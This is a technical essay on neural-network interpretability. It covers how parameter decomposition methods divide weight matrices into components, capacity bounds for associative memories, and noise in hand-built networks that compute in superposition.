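Multiplying every term by 2/3 corrects the sum but has the same problem as the 32-term split of the identity in 16 dimensions. When only the first feature is present, its own term multiplies it by 3.33 instead of 5, and the two terms that should be inactive supply the remaining 1.67. The trace argument rules out every other choice of read and write vectors too, because any choice that worked would require 3 to equal 2.

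The shortfall grows with the number of features. If C feature directions are spread evenly over d dimensions, and equally scaled terms f fᵀ add up to the identity, each term alone returns only d/C of its feature. With 24,576 directions in 768 dimensions, that is about 3 per cent.

Heimersheim agrees with the answer APD is meant to give, that 5I is a single component of rank two. We can still write 5I as the sum of two rank-one terms, but neither has a separate function. An input along any of the three features needs at least one of the terms and usually both. Any other pair of perpendicular directions would work equally well, so only the sum has a fixed meaning. A linear map therefore has d separate rank-one components only when it has d independent features. With more features than that, it behaves as one indivisible component.

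Bushnaq and colleagues tested this in the SPD paper. They took the toy model that stores five features in two dimensions and inserted an identity matrix in the middle, so that all five features pass through it. Given 20 terms, SPD used only two of appreciable size for the identity matrix. With 40 features in ten dimensions, it used ten. Both counts match the number of dimensions, as the algebra requires, whereas assigning one term to each feature would have given five and 40. APD failed to find the right components in this model.

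Treating such a map as one part also shortens the description, which Braun and colleagues measure in bits. Naming one component out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, so naming two terms that always act together takes 20 bits if they are separate components and 10 if they are a single one. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* gives an example in which the larger unit is also easier to understand. Suppose a network stores the time of day as the angle of a vector in a plane, like the hand of a 24-hour clock. A mechanism that moves the time three hours later is a rotation by 45 degrees, and two rank-one terms perform it for every possible time. A transcoder would tend to learn a separate latent for each time of day, which would be less accurate and would hide the rotation.

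A nonlinearity after the matrix changes the count. In the same toy model, the matrix that expands two dimensions back into five has five components, even though their read vectors all lie in a plane, because the ReLU removes the negative interference from the four absent features.

### Should the parts add up to more than the weights?

A reader of the SPD paper took results like these as a sign that the method was going wrong. The reader argued that if a network uses the same weights for many computations, the parts responsible for those computations should add up to more than the weights. A method that forces the parts to add up exactly to W could then find only an ordinary basis or the whole linear map, and would miss the structure that superposition creates.

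The three-vector example shows that the objection has some merit. If each part alone must produce W's full output for its feature, the parts add up to more than W, by a factor of C/d when the features are spread evenly. This leaves open whether W contains such parts.

Bushnaq replied that SPD returns a single linear map when the network uses the matrix as one. If nonlinearities follow the matrix and the network uses them to compute different things, SPD will usually find many more terms. He also rejected the idea that superposition means counting the same weights more than once. If an entry in a weight matrix is 5, one circuit can contribute 3 and another 2. Sharing weights this way causes interference, but the circuits' contributions still add up to the original weights.

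*Circuits in Superposition 2* contains a construction that works this way. From the second layer on, it defines each matrix of the large network as W = Σ E_t w_t U_t. Here w_t is the small weight matrix of circuit t, U_t collects that circuit's inputs from the neurons of the large network, and E_t spreads its results over a set of neurons there. The circuits' contributions add up to W by definition, even though the network has fewer neurons than the circuits have between them. Bushnaq added that he had been unable to find any general scheme for computation in superposition without this property. (He also holds that a network cannot contain more circuits than weights, which is a separate claim.)

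The construction answers the reader's general argument because many computations share its weights and the parts still add up exactly. It is weaker evidence about trained networks, since people designed it, and a failure to find alternatives may only reflect where they have looked. The case is clearer for a purely linear map. Parts that add up to more than W may conveniently describe what happens to each feature, but nobody can remove one of them from the matrix and leave the others in place.

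The same reasoning separates parameter decomposition from methods that suffer from feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary yields ever finer features. In the SPD paper's example, a transcoder trained on a linear layer can keep adding latents without limit, and the new latents are active more rarely and fit the data better. If a parameter decomposition added rank-one terms in the same way, its terms would no longer add up to W.

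### Matrices that carry results back

The disagreement matters in practice for output matrices, which carry the neurons' results back to the residual stream, because no nonlinearity directly follows them. SPD's clearest result on this comes from a toy network that approximates 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues did not know in advance whether its output matrix would have one component per function or act as a single map. SPD split the matrix into 50 rank-one terms, but many of these were causally important at once even when the input had only one feature, so Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the 50 terms form one component of rank 50.

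APD had earlier split the same matrix into 100 components, roughly one per function. Bushnaq and colleagues consider that result a mistake caused by a poor setting for the number of components active at once. The linear limit supports their view, because the output matrix takes input from 50 neurons. If the network uses the matrix's output linearly, at most 50 components can each implement a separate function exactly. With 100 components, the separation could only be approximate, and parts of one function would appear in another's component. This fits Braun and colleagues' report that some of APD's components partly represented secondary features.

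Bushnaq expects this pattern to be common. He thinks that when building computation in superposition into a network with a residual stream, it is often best to use an output matrix as one global linear map, because giving each circuit its own term to write its result back adds a lot of noise for little benefit. He said that he made this mistake in the first *Circuits in Superposition* post, and that Linda Linsefors, his co-author on the second, corrected him.

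The reader was not persuaded, because every output matrix in a language model has a direct linear path to the logits, the scores from which the model computes the probability of each next token. If linear use means a single component, it would be hard to learn anything about these matrices from SPD. The reader had hoped for groups of terms that each carry the result of one computation, and saw their absence as a sign that something was wrong. The reader also doubted that interference is just noise, since real data are highly structured and training might arrange overlapping features so that the interference helps the model. Bushnaq disagreed that this could work in general, and said that if it did, it would be strong evidence that superposition was the wrong framework for describing the network.

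The reader's complaint is partly about usefulness, which the algebra can't address. Describing an output matrix as one map of rank 50 is correct but not very informative. However, a matrix with a direct linear path can also be used nonlinearly, because in every layer but the last its output also reaches the nonlinearities of later layers, which might separate more components. The toy network can't show how often this happens. It has no later layer, its embedding is fixed during training so it can't learn how features should overlap, and Heimersheim and Bushnaq both now accept that it probably doesn't perform computation in superposition.

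One apparent sign of feature splitting in that network has since disappeared. When Bushnaq and colleagues set the minimality penalty too high, the output matrix broke up into about one term per feature, and many of these terms also had small causal importance for other features. In their post announcing VPD, they attribute this to a mathematical bug that allowed negative causal importances. They add that the breakup appeared when they raised the penalty, whereas feature splitting in the usual sense appears when the dictionary grows.

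### Weight linearity

Heimersheim distinguishes two easily confused assumptions. The weaker is that for every combination of a network's mechanisms, some setting of the weights performs just that combination. If the mechanisms are A, B and C, there are weights for A and B without C, for A alone, and so on. He calls this mechanistic faithfulness, following Bushnaq, though it is weaker than the requirement of the same name in the VPD paper. Weight linearity adds that the weights for all three mechanisms equal the weights for A and B plus the weights for C, and likewise for every other way of dividing them up. Methods such as SPD and VPD rely on weight linearity because they remove a mechanism by subtracting its component.

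For the three features in a plane, even the milder assumption fails. The three vectors add up to zero, so v₃ = −v₁ − v₂, and any matrix that multiplies v₁ and v₂ by 5 must also multiply v₃ by 5. We therefore can't remove the matrix's effect on one feature and keep its effect on the other two, whether by subtracting a part or by retraining the matrix from scratch. The three-part description of this map would fail even if the parts didn't have to add up to W.

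With a nonlinearity, one of the two assumptions can hold without the other. Consider a ReLU neuron that adds two inputs and subtracts 1. If the inputs are 0.8 and 0.6, it outputs 0.4. If we remove the weight on the second input, the sum is 0.8 − 1, and the neuron outputs zero. Removing the first weight instead also gives zero. A neuron that subtracted only 0.4 would respond to the first input alone, but subtracting the second input's weight from the original neuron doesn't produce it. Heimersheim's main worry is that whenever several inputs feed one neuron, removing some of them shifts the effective threshold for the rest, so a network's weights would have to be rather special for subtraction to separate its mechanisms.

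There is little evidence that trained networks have such weights. Braun and colleagues call weight linearity "the assumption of parameter linearity" and treat it as an empirical question for any network larger than a toy model. It held approximately in all the networks they studied. In the network with 100 functions, they removed random combinations of inactive components and found that the output changed little. They also note that the known constructions for computation in superposition satisfy the assumption, up to errors that grow with the noise in the network's outputs.

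Heimersheim finds the toy examples unsatisfying because in both the model of superposition and a hand-coded network with separate neurons for each function, one can assign every weight to exactly one component, so subtraction is bound to work. Neurons in real models probably serve several mechanisms at once, and he knew of no trained model that had been shown to share its neurons in the way the constructions describe. He sees the constructions as a reason for optimism but is unsure whether weight linearity holds.

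## The counting argument for a single layer

A linear map has at most d components because the network uses Wx directly, including any errors. But networks often process Wx more crudely, for example by comparing it with a list of possible answers and keeping the best match, or by feeding it to neurons that output zero below a threshold. These steps remove small errors, so the matrix can hold far more components than it has dimensions. To estimate how many, we can build a matrix from components we choose, calculate how strongly they interfere, and find the number at which the interference overwhelms the signal. This estimates how many components a matrix can hold, though a trained network may hold far fewer.

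### What the argument assumes

The estimate rests on five premises, and any of them can fail.

The read vectors have to be nearly orthogonal. When the input lies along one component's read vector, an idle component responds in proportion to the overlap of the two read vectors. For random directions in 1,000 dimensions the overlap is about 0.03, so each idle component adds about 3 per cent of a full response. If the overlap were 0.9, any input that engaged one component would engage the other almost as much, and the network could hardly use them separately. Near-orthogonality also keeps reading simple, because the feature directions can then serve as their own read vectors, as *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) points out.

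Only a few components can be active at once. An input with z active features is a sum of z directions, so an idle component picks up z small overlaps, which typically add up to about √(z/d). In 1,000 dimensions, this interference is about 0.03 for one active feature and 0.3 for a hundred. With a thousand active features, it is as strong as a real signal. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same √(z/d) estimate. Adler and Shavit treat sparsity as a prerequisite for any kind of superposition, but *Circuits in Superposition* cautions that nobody knows whether real data are sparse in the way that would lead a network to learn many rarely used circuits.

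We check each component only by the network's final output on the inputs that need it, so Wx can contain errors that don't affect the output. A stricter requirement lowers capacity. Hopfield networks, a classic model of memory, have to reproduce each stored pattern in full, and they hold only about 0.14d patterns. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) cite this figure for comparison in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) observe that capacity rises from the order of d to the order of d² if the network only has to pick the right item from a fixed list.

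A nonlinearity has to discard whatever falls below a threshold. Otherwise, every leftover passes to the next step and the linear limit applies again. The flat part of a ReLU can do this, and so can choosing the largest of many scores. Neurons don't have to be inactive most of the time for this to work. *Circuits in Superposition 2* gives the example of ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which is flat below 0, where both neurons are off, and above 1, where both are on. This matters because about 20 per cent of the MLP neurons in GPT-2 are active at a time, far more than we would expect from the simplest constructions.

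Finally, the count holds only if interference adds up like random noise. Ten thousand contributions of size 0.001 with random signs typically sum to about 0.1, because the sum grows with the square root of the number of terms. If they all had the same sign, they would sum to 10. *Circuits in Superposition 2* assumes that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated, and notes that circuits doing similar things can produce errors that add systematically.

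Small trained models give some evidence on whether interference behaves like random noise. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note, reports on two models with 100 features in 20 dimensions, trained from different random seeds. The useful weights were clearly positive in both models, while the interference was independent between them, so it looked like noise. In models trained for longer, however, the interference became more structured. When the features came in two groups that never occurred together, the overlaps between groups varied more than those within a group, and some were large and negative. Training can apparently put the worst interference where it does little harm, so an estimate based on random noise may be too pessimistic for such data.

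Olah and colleagues also question weight linearity, which the counting argument assumes. Suppose a network stores two features in a single dimension, one as positive numbers and the other as negative numbers, and has to double both. A single weight of 2 is enough. Adding a weight of 2 for each feature would give 4, so the shared weight behaves more like a maximum than a sum. We could call it a single component, but Olah and colleagues find that less natural when features overlap only partly. The problem doesn't arise in the counting argument because W is constructed as a sum, which is one more reason not to read the argument as a description of trained networks.

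### Picking the best match

An associative memory stores pairs, so that presenting one member (the key) retrieves the other (the answer). The simplest kind is a d×d matrix that adds up one outer product per pair:

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ.

Here v_c is the key and u_c the answer, and all of them are random unit vectors. To look up key v_i, we compute Wv_i and take its inner product with every answer in the list. The answer with the highest score wins. The score of answer u_j is

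u_j·Wv_i = Σ_c (u_j·u_c)(v_c·v_i).

For the right answer, j = i, the term with c = i is exactly 1. Every other term is the product of two small overlaps of about 1/√d each, so its size is about 1/d. There are nearly C such terms with random signs, and together they come to about √C/d. A wrong answer has the same noise but lacks the 1. (Two of its terms contain only one small overlap and are about 1/√d in size, which makes little difference here.)

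With d = 1,000 and C = 10,000, the noise is 100/1,000 = 0.1. The largest of 10,000 random scores is about √(2 ln 10,000), or 4.3, times the typical size, so the best wrong answer scores about 0.45, well below the right answer's average of 1. The right score also varies by about 0.1, so a mistake depends on the gap between the right score and each wrong one. This gap averages 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.15, and a mistake requires it to fall nearly seven standard deviations below that average. Across all 100 million combinations of a key and a wrong answer, the chance of any mistake is about one in a thousand.

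This 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a rank of at most 1,000, yet it holds 10,000 working parts, each the outer product for one pair. If we delete one pair's outer product, the score of its right answer drops from about 1 to about 0 and the pair is lost. Deleting any other outer product changes that score by about 0.001. The number of parts is still only 1 per cent of the matrix's million parameters.

With C = 1,000,000, the noise rises to 1,000/1,000 = 1, as large as the signal. The highest-scoring wrong answer scores about 5.3, and a right answer that scores exactly 1 ranks below roughly 160,000 wrong ones, so recall fails.

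The strict form of ablation causes trouble much earlier, because mechanistic faithfulness has to hold even when an adversary chooses which unneeded components to remove. With 10,000 pairs, about half of the unneeded terms lower any given wrong score. An adversary who removed those terms would raise that score to about C/(πd), or 3.2, well above the right answer's score. The remaining unneeded terms would all push the score up, so they wouldn't cancel as random noise does. Such attacks begin to succeed at around 2,000 pairs in a matrix of this size. At that point the memory still holds more components than dimensions, but only about twice as many, and this limit grows with d instead of d². Random removals don't cause this damage, so whether this matrix has 10,000 components depends partly on how adversarial a test we think is fair.

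### The right answer from the wrong vector

It may seem that 10,000 components in 1,000 dimensions must violate the limit for linear maps, since W itself is linear. To see why they don't, look at the vector that W produces before anything compares it with the answers:

Wv_i = u_i + Σ_{c≠i} (v_c·v_i)u_c.

The term u_i has squared length 1. Each of the other 9,999 terms has a squared length of about 1/1,000, and because they are nearly perpendicular, their squared lengths roughly add, giving a total of about 10. The squared length of Wv_i is therefore about 11, of which the correct component contributes 1.

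If we keep only that component, the final answer stays the same, but the hidden vector's length drops from 3.3 to 1, and the cosine of the angle between the old and new vectors is only about 0.3. The proof of the linear limit required each component to reproduce Wf_c on its own feature f_c, and no component here comes close to doing that. The proof therefore doesn't conflict with the memory, which is judged by its final answer.

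The error has a length of about 3.2, three times that of the signal, but it does no harm because it points in no particular direction. Spread over 1,000 dimensions, it contributes only about 0.1 along any one answer's direction, which is the noise we found before. A later layer that depended on the whole vector would still get mostly interference. A decomposition method would count thousands of components as necessary for each input if it compared only the hidden vectors, but just one if it compared final answers.

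### How capacity grows with the parameter count

The requirement that √C/d be small suggests that C can grow roughly with d², the number of parameters. Nichani and colleagues proved this up to logarithmic factors. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues later found the exact constant in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026). They proved that for large random memories, the plain sum of outer products recalls every pair if d² is more than 8C ln C.

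The factor of 8 comes from the expected number of mistakes. A given wrong answer beats the right one with probability of about exp(−d²/(4C)), and there are about C² combinations of a key and a wrong answer, so the expected number of mistakes is about C²·exp(−d²/(4C)). This falls below 1 once d² exceeds 8C ln C. For d = 1,000, C can reach about 13,000 pairs.

Barnfield and colleagues showed that a better matrix than the plain sum can recall every pair as long as d² exceeds 2C ln C, and that no matrix can when d² is below this value. For d = 1,000, the limit is about 46,000 pairs. The plain sum works for most keys up to this limit, but it fails on the few whose right score happens to be low. The improved matrix reserves a small block of coordinates for extra outer products for just those keys. Giorlandino and colleagues found a similar pattern in matrices they trained on the task. The wrong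 scores keep their random spread, while training raises the right scores to just above the largest wrong score, with much less variation than in the plain sum.

The proof that no matrix can do better uses the inner product of matrices. To recall pair i correctly, W must have a positive inner product with the matrix (u_i − u_j)v_iᵀ for every wrong answer j. If a sum of these matrices with positive weights equals zero, the inner product of W with that sum would have to be both zero and positive, so no suitable W exists. Barnfield and colleagues showed how to construct such a sum whenever d² is below 2C ln C.

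Giorlandino and colleagues give a simpler reason to expect this scale. A random matrix ranks the right answer first for one key with probability 1/C. If the keys were independent, it would do so for all C keys with probability exp(−C ln C). Adjusting the matrix's d² free parameters can plausibly make up for such a low probability only if C ln C is at most of order d². The capacity is therefore smaller than the parameter count by a logarithmic factor.

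Their results also show how little the rank says about the number of stored pairs. They calculated the capacity of matrices whose rank is only a fraction of d. At half the full rank, the limit on C ln C falls from 0.50d² to 0.46d², and at a quarter it falls to 0.31d². By this formula, a 1,000×1,000 matrix of rank 250 can store about 30,000 pairs, or 120 for each unit of rank. (Large random memories approach these limits slowly, and the matrices that Giorlandino and colleagues trained stored somewhat more than the formula predicts.)

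Overlapping vectors are essential to this capacity, since a memory that insists on perpendicular keys stops at d pairs.

Transformers can use the same scheme for facts. Nichani and colleagues designed a task in which a sequence contains a subject, such as a country, and a relation, such as "capital", among irrelevant tokens. The model has to produce the matching answer. They proved that a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer can get every fact right if the number of parameters in either layer grows in proportion to the number of facts, again up to logarithmic factors. This result shows only that such weights exist, not that training finds them. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) studied training by gradient descent, and in some settings a one-layer transformer reached the best possible scaling with parameter count.

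These results make it plausible that a language model stores many more facts in a matrix than the matrix has dimensions. They are weaker evidence that each fact is a separate component. The embeddings in the theory are random, while related facts in a real model probably share directions. A trained matrix may also recall every fact without being a sum of terms that one can remove independently.

### Sharing neurons

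The matrix that feeds an MLP layer passes its output to neurons, each of which applies its own threshold. Like most matrices inside a network, it isn't followed by a search through a list of answers. The number of components it can hold therefore depends on how those components share the neurons.

Let W have N rows, one for each neuron, and d columns. Each of the C components reads along a random unit vector and writes with weight 1 to S randomly chosen neurons. There are CS connections in total, so each neuron serves CS/N components on average. An input with z active features gives each idle component a response of about √(z/d), and the neuron adds up CS/N of these responses. Because their signs are random, the noise is the square root of the number of responses times the size of each:

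noise ≈ √(CS/N) · √(z/d) = √(zCS/(Nd)).

An active component sends a signal of 1 to each of its neurons. The noise must stay well below 1, so C must stay well below Nd/(zS). When z and S are small, this bound can be far larger than both N and d.

*Circuits in Superposition* derived a more general formula for small networks of any size. It reduces to this one when each small network has one input and one neuron, and S is the logarithm of the number of neurons in the large network. The reader who found the post's mistakes about deeper networks confirmed the noise estimate for a single layer.

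If N = d = 1,000, S = 5 and C = 5,000, each neuron serves 25 components. With one active feature, each of the 25 responses is about 0.032, and their sum, the noise, is about 5 × 0.032 = 0.16. The noise rises to 0.5 with ten active features and 1.0 with 40. If each neuron has a bias of −0.5, it fires when its input is above 0.5, halfway between no signal and a full one. The table shows how many of the 1,000 neurons should fire and how many of the others fire by mistake, assuming the noise is normally distributed.

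| Active components z | Noise per neuron | Neurons that should fire | Neurons that fire by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 5 | about 1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | about 50 | about 150 |
| 40 | 1.0 | about 180 | about 250 |

With one active component the scheme works very well, and the matrix holds five times as many components as it has rows or columns. With ten active, noise is already a problem, even though C is only a quarter of Nd/(zS), which is now 20,000. The requirement that C be well below Nd/(zS) is therefore a real restriction. To bring the noise back to 0.16 with ten components active, we would have to cut C to 500, half the number of dimensions.

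Larger matrices can hold more components because Nd grows with the square of the width. With N = d = 10,000 and ten active components, the same noise level allows 50,000 components, again five times the width. The advantage over one component per dimension is therefore largest in wide layers with very sparse activity, and it can easily be missed in a calculation for a small model.

Each component uses several neurons, even though fewer would mean less noise, because two active components sometimes share a neuron, which then receives 2 instead of 1. If S were 1, such a collision would double the value we read for the component. With S = 5, we can average the five neurons, and one collision changes the average only from 1 to 1.2. *Circuits in Superposition 2* assigns neurons so that no two circuit neurons share more than one neuron of the large network, so a collision between two of them can't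 change the average by more than this.

Spreading a component over a few neurons also limits the harm from removals chosen to do the most damage, because each neuron combines only 25 components, compared with 10,000 for each score in the associative memory. With one active feature, removing exactly the idle components that lower a neuron's input raises the noise from 0.16 to about 0.3, which is still below the threshold.

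Moving the threshold can help too. Li and colleagues studied a layer of threshold units that computes the logical AND of every pair of features, one unit per pair, from a vector that stores the features in superposition. A unit receives about 2 if both its features are active, 1 if only one is, and 0 if neither is. Pairs with both features active are much rarer than the others, so setting the threshold above the midpoint of 1.5 helps by giving the more numerous pairs more protection from noise. When the number of active features is very small compared with the total, this reduces the number of dimensions required to a quarter of what the midpoint threshold needs.

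They also found that adding up the error probabilities of all the units can overstate the chance that any error occurs. Many units read the same features, so errors come in rare bursts when one unlucky overlap causes many at once. For 10,000 features with ten active, and 50 million units reading from them, their leading formula gives about 1,840 dimensions if the threshold is at the midpoint and the average number of errors has to approach zero. It gives about 1,150 if the threshold is at its best value and all the outputs only have to be correct with high probability.

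Li and colleagues give every AND its own unit, so only the stored vector is in superposition. Hänni and colleagues proved that the neurons can be in superposition too. In their network, each neuron reads a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it fires if at least two features in its subset are active. The network tests whether features a and b are both active by averaging all the neurons whose subsets contain both. If a is active along with some third feature but b is not, only the few of these neurons that also read the third feature fire, so the average stays close to zero. For m features stored in superposition, the number of neurons required grows roughly as m^(2/3), while the number of ANDs grows as m². Hänni and colleagues also showed that a wide enough layer with random weights allows similar readouts, so training may not have to discover the arrangement from scratch.

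Trained examples are still rare. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, revisited the toy task of computing 100 functions with 50 neurons. They penalised the fourth power of the error instead of its square, which punishes large errors on single features much more heavily. The trained layer appeared to compute all 100 functions in superposition, and each feature had its own sparse set of neurons, much as in the construction. This gives some support to the idea that components share neurons. However, the example is small, and the layer computes twice as many functions as it has neurons but no more than it has inputs.

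### Known word pairs

The reader who objected to SPD's treatment of linear maps proposed a more realistic case, in which a language model recognises certain pairs of adjacent tokens (bigrams), such as "New York". The residual stream holds the sum of a vector for the first token and a vector for the second, and for each known pair an MLP layer writes a particular vector back. According to the reader, this is how GPT-2 encodes known bigrams. There can be many more known pairs than dimensions. The reader asked whether SPD should then split the matrix that feeds the MLP's neurons into components that each respond to a single pair.

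Bushnaq's first thought was that there should be one component per bigram, active only for that bigram, but he wanted to think about the exact setup before ruling out complications. If he is right, the matrix would have more components than dimensions because the language has more bigrams than the matrix has dimensions, which makes this a more natural example than a random memory.

The read vectors are not nearly orthogonal when pairs share a token. "New York" and "New Jersey" share their first token, so their read vectors overlap by 1/2 if all the token vectors are perpendicular and have equal length. The neurons can still separate the pairs with a threshold of about 0.75, since the full pair gives 1 and a shared token gives 0.5. But a neuron that serves two pairs beginning with "New" receives 0.5 from each whenever that token appears, and the total of 1 passes the threshold even if neither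 pair is present. The noise formula leaves out this interference because it is systematic. It should be uncommon if neurons are assigned to pairs at random. With 40 known pairs beginning with "New", each using five of 3,072 neurons, about 6 per cent of the neurons that serve "New York" also serve another of these pairs.

We can also divide the same matrix by token instead of by pair. Each pair's read vector is the sum of two token vectors, so we can collect everything that reads "New" as a first token into one rank-one term, everything that reads "York" as a second token into another, and so on. These terms still sum to W. A thousand first tokens and a thousand second tokens give 2,000 terms, however many of the million possible pairs the model has learned. This division is the natural one for the network of Hänni and colleagues, which handles every pair of features at once. Its input matrix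 has one term per feature, although the layer computes far more functions than there are features.

For a layer with separate neurons for each known pair, Bushnaq's answer better satisfies minimality, because the input "New York" needs one component if the components correspond to pairs and two if they correspond to tokens.

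## How much interference is tolerable

The single-layer estimate requires the number of components to stay well below Nd/(zS), but doesn't specify how far below. In a deep network, leftover noise becomes input to the next layer, which can amplify it. A test that removes components can also remove exactly those whose contributions were cancelling the others. Both effects lower the number of components a matrix can hold. In theory, that number still exceeds the number of dimensions by a wide margin if the network is wide enough, but in the one hand-built test of depth at a width of 1,000, noise eliminated nearly all of that excess.

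### Noise in deeper networks

The 2024 version of *Circuits in Superposition* was wrong about deeper networks. It extended its single-layer result to later layers by induction, assuming that the small networks could absorb any noise below a fixed level. Correcting the error required embedding the small networks differently, not just making a better estimate.

The corrected construction of June 2025 packs T circuits, each a small network w neurons wide, into a large network of width D. The circuits have more neurons in total than the large network (Tw > D), but only z circuits are active on any input. The construction copies each circuit neuron onto S neurons of the large network and averages those S neurons to get its value. Each circuit adds a term of rank at most w to each weight matrix, so T circuits supply up to Tw rank-one components.

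Neurons of the same circuit never share a network neuron, because they are often active together. Neurons of different circuits share at most one. Evenly spaced sets can achieve this if the spacings are chosen well. With S = 3, the sets {0, 1, 2} and {0, 2, 4} share two neurons, but {0, 5, 10} and {0, 7, 14} share only one. The assignment also changes at every layer, so that a circuit doesn't keep the same neighbours. Otherwise the noise a circuit picked up in one layer would be correlated with its overlaps in the next, and the errors would be much larger. (The researchers noticed this only when they wrote the code.)

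Errors can arise in three ways. An active circuit's signal can spill into other circuits that share its neurons (the embedding overlap error). Errors from the previous layer can pass through the weights (the propagation error). Noise can also switch a neuron on or off when it should be in the other state, but this error is negligible because the estimates of the other two already assume that such neurons let all the noise through.

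Two neurons from different circuits share a network neuron with probability of about wS²/D. If they do, the average over S copies picks up 1/S of the other neuron's signal. The mean squared overlap error is therefore (wS²/D)·(1/S²) = w/D from one active circuit, and zw/D from z active circuits. This average does not depend on the redundancy S, but redundancy helps in the worst case, because a circuit that overlaps with every active circuit still receives an error of only about z/S.

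In the first layer this is the only error, because whoever builds the network can place the circuits' inputs where they add no other error. A trained model could do the same. From the second layer on, each layer's input is the previous layer's output, which includes small amounts of noise in circuits that are supposed to be idle.

An idle circuit's activations should be zero, but its weights are still in the matrix. They process noise like any other input and write the result to neurons that active circuits also use. Each of the T circuits carries noise with a mean square of zw/D, and a fraction w/D of it reaches a given active circuit. If these contributions are uncorrelated, their mean squares add to T·(w/D)·(zw/D) = zTw²/D². The error therefore depends on all the circuits in the network, not only the active ones.

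| Layer | Typical noise in an idle circuit | Typical noise in an active circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | √(zw/D) | √((z − 1)w/D) |
| 2 | √(zw/D) | √(zTw²/D²) |
| l, for l above 2 | √(zw/D) | √((l − 1)zTw²/D²) |

For circuits one neuron wide, the second-layer noise is √(zT/D²). This matches the earlier single-layer formula once we average over a component's S neurons, which removes the factor S. They match because we derived that formula assuming the layer's inputs were in superposition, as they are here from the second layer on.

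Noise accumulates in active circuits but not in idle ones, because the idle circuits' ReLUs reset it to zero. This assumes that an idle circuit still outputs exactly zero when its input is slightly wrong. A network neuron used only by idle circuits then stays off, so noise can travel only through neurons that active circuits turn on. Otherwise, with T circuits of width w in D neurons, each layer would multiply the error by about √(Tw/D), which is greater than one whenever there is superposition. For 557 circuits of width four in 1,000 neurons, the factor is about 1.5 per layer, or more than sevenfold over five layers.

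Any neuron that lets a signal through also lets noise through, so the construction works only if each circuit uses a small fraction of the neurons. One of the researchers has preliminary evidence that training produces the same solution. In her toy models with a single computational layer, circuits connected sparsely to neurons only when she added noise to the inputs to imitate the later layers of a deep network. She considers the evidence weak because the models minimised squared error, which does little to favour separate circuits. The result is still a reason for caution about toy models with one layer, because they leave out the largest source of error.

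### Storage is much cheaper than computation

For the average error to be small, √(zTw²/D²) must be small, so T must stay well below D²/(zw²). Keeping every circuit accurate on every possible input requires a smaller T. There are roughly T^z ways to choose which z circuits are active, and the largest of n random errors is about √(2 ln n) times the typical one. With n ≈ T^z, the worst squared error is larger than the average by a factor of order z·ln T, which reduces the capacity to about D²/(z²w²) circuits, ignoring logarithmic factors.

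If the network only has to store the circuits' activations and never compute with them, it can hold on the order of (1/w)·exp(D/(8zw)) circuits, which grows exponentially with the width D. With D = 1,000, w = 4 and one active circuit, this is about nine trillion, compared with 62,500 for computation. Storage allows more circuits because only the active ones add noise to a stored vector, whereas every matrix multiplication involves the weights of all of them.

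The exponential advantage appears only when the layer is wide and few circuits are active at once. With three active and the same widths, the storage formula gives about 8,000 and the computation formula about 7,000. Both formulas leave out constants, so they don't show which is actually larger at this size.

Reading features from a stored vector also requires little width, as long as each result has its own neuron. Li and colleagues found that the width needed to compute the AND of every pair of m stored features grows only with z·ln m when z is very small compared with m. The constant factor depends on the threshold and on how success is defined. It is 16 if the threshold is at the midpoint and the expected number of errors must vanish, and 2 if the threshold is at its best value and all outputs must be right with high probability. The width required therefore differs by a factor of eight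 between these two cases.

### Rotations in a hand-built network

A December 2025 test of the corrected construction used weights set by hand. Each circuit rotated a two-dimensional vector five times, once per layer, by its own randomly chosen angle. A network of 1,000 neurons held 557 of these circuits, each four neurons wide. Together the circuits had 2,228 neurons, a little over twice as many as the network, and the network held six copies of each.

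A plain rotation would pass small errors on instead of removing them, so the researchers gave each circuit an on-indicator, a number that is 1 if the circuit is active and 0 if it is idle. For each rotated coordinate, a neuron adds twice the indicator to the coordinate, subtracts 1 and applies the ReLU. The readout then subtracts the indicator. If the indicator is 1 and the coordinate is 0.6, the neuron outputs 0.6 + 2 − 1 = 1.6 and the readout is 0.6. If the indicator is 0 and noise produces a coordinate of 0.2, the ReLU receives 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 and the neuron outputs 0.

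The indicator must also be protected from errors, because a single ReLU with the required slope would double a small error in every layer. Two ReLUs can prevent this by forming a step function that returns 0 for any value below 0.25 and 1 for any value above 0.75.

The original design also relied on the weights of different circuits being uncorrelated, but they were correlated because all the rotation circuits handle their indicators in the same way. The researchers separated out the weights the circuits had in common and balanced them so that their interference averaged to zero.

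The network worked for a few layers. The vectors had length 1, so guessing their average would give an error of 1. The average circuit beat this baseline for the first four rotations with one circuit active, and for the first three with two or three active. All 557 circuits beat it for the first two rotations with one active, but only for the first rotation with two active. With three active, at least one circuit failed to beat it on the first rotation.

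Theory had predicted much smaller errors, with a mean squared error of only a few hundredths by the last rotation when one circuit is active. The predictions were good while errors stayed small. But once noise pushed some idle indicators above 0.25, neurons that should have been off switched on and let more noise through, which switched on further neurons. The researchers call this a "seizure". This runaway effect puts a fairly sharp limit on tolerable interference. The mechanism that repairs a circuit's idle state in every layer still works just below that limit but adds to the noise just above it.

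One of the researchers later wrote that the theory holds when T(w/D)² is below about 0.004, which in this network means fewer than 250 circuits. But 250 circuits of width four need exactly 1,000 neurons, as many as the network has, so they would fit without superposition. At the threshold, the circuits together have 0.004·D/w times as many neurons as the network. If the same threshold applied to a network of width 10,000, it would allow 25,000 circuits of width four, which together have ten times as many neurons as the network. The quadratic growth in capacity may therefore be real but not show up in any network small enough to run on a laptop, as this one was.

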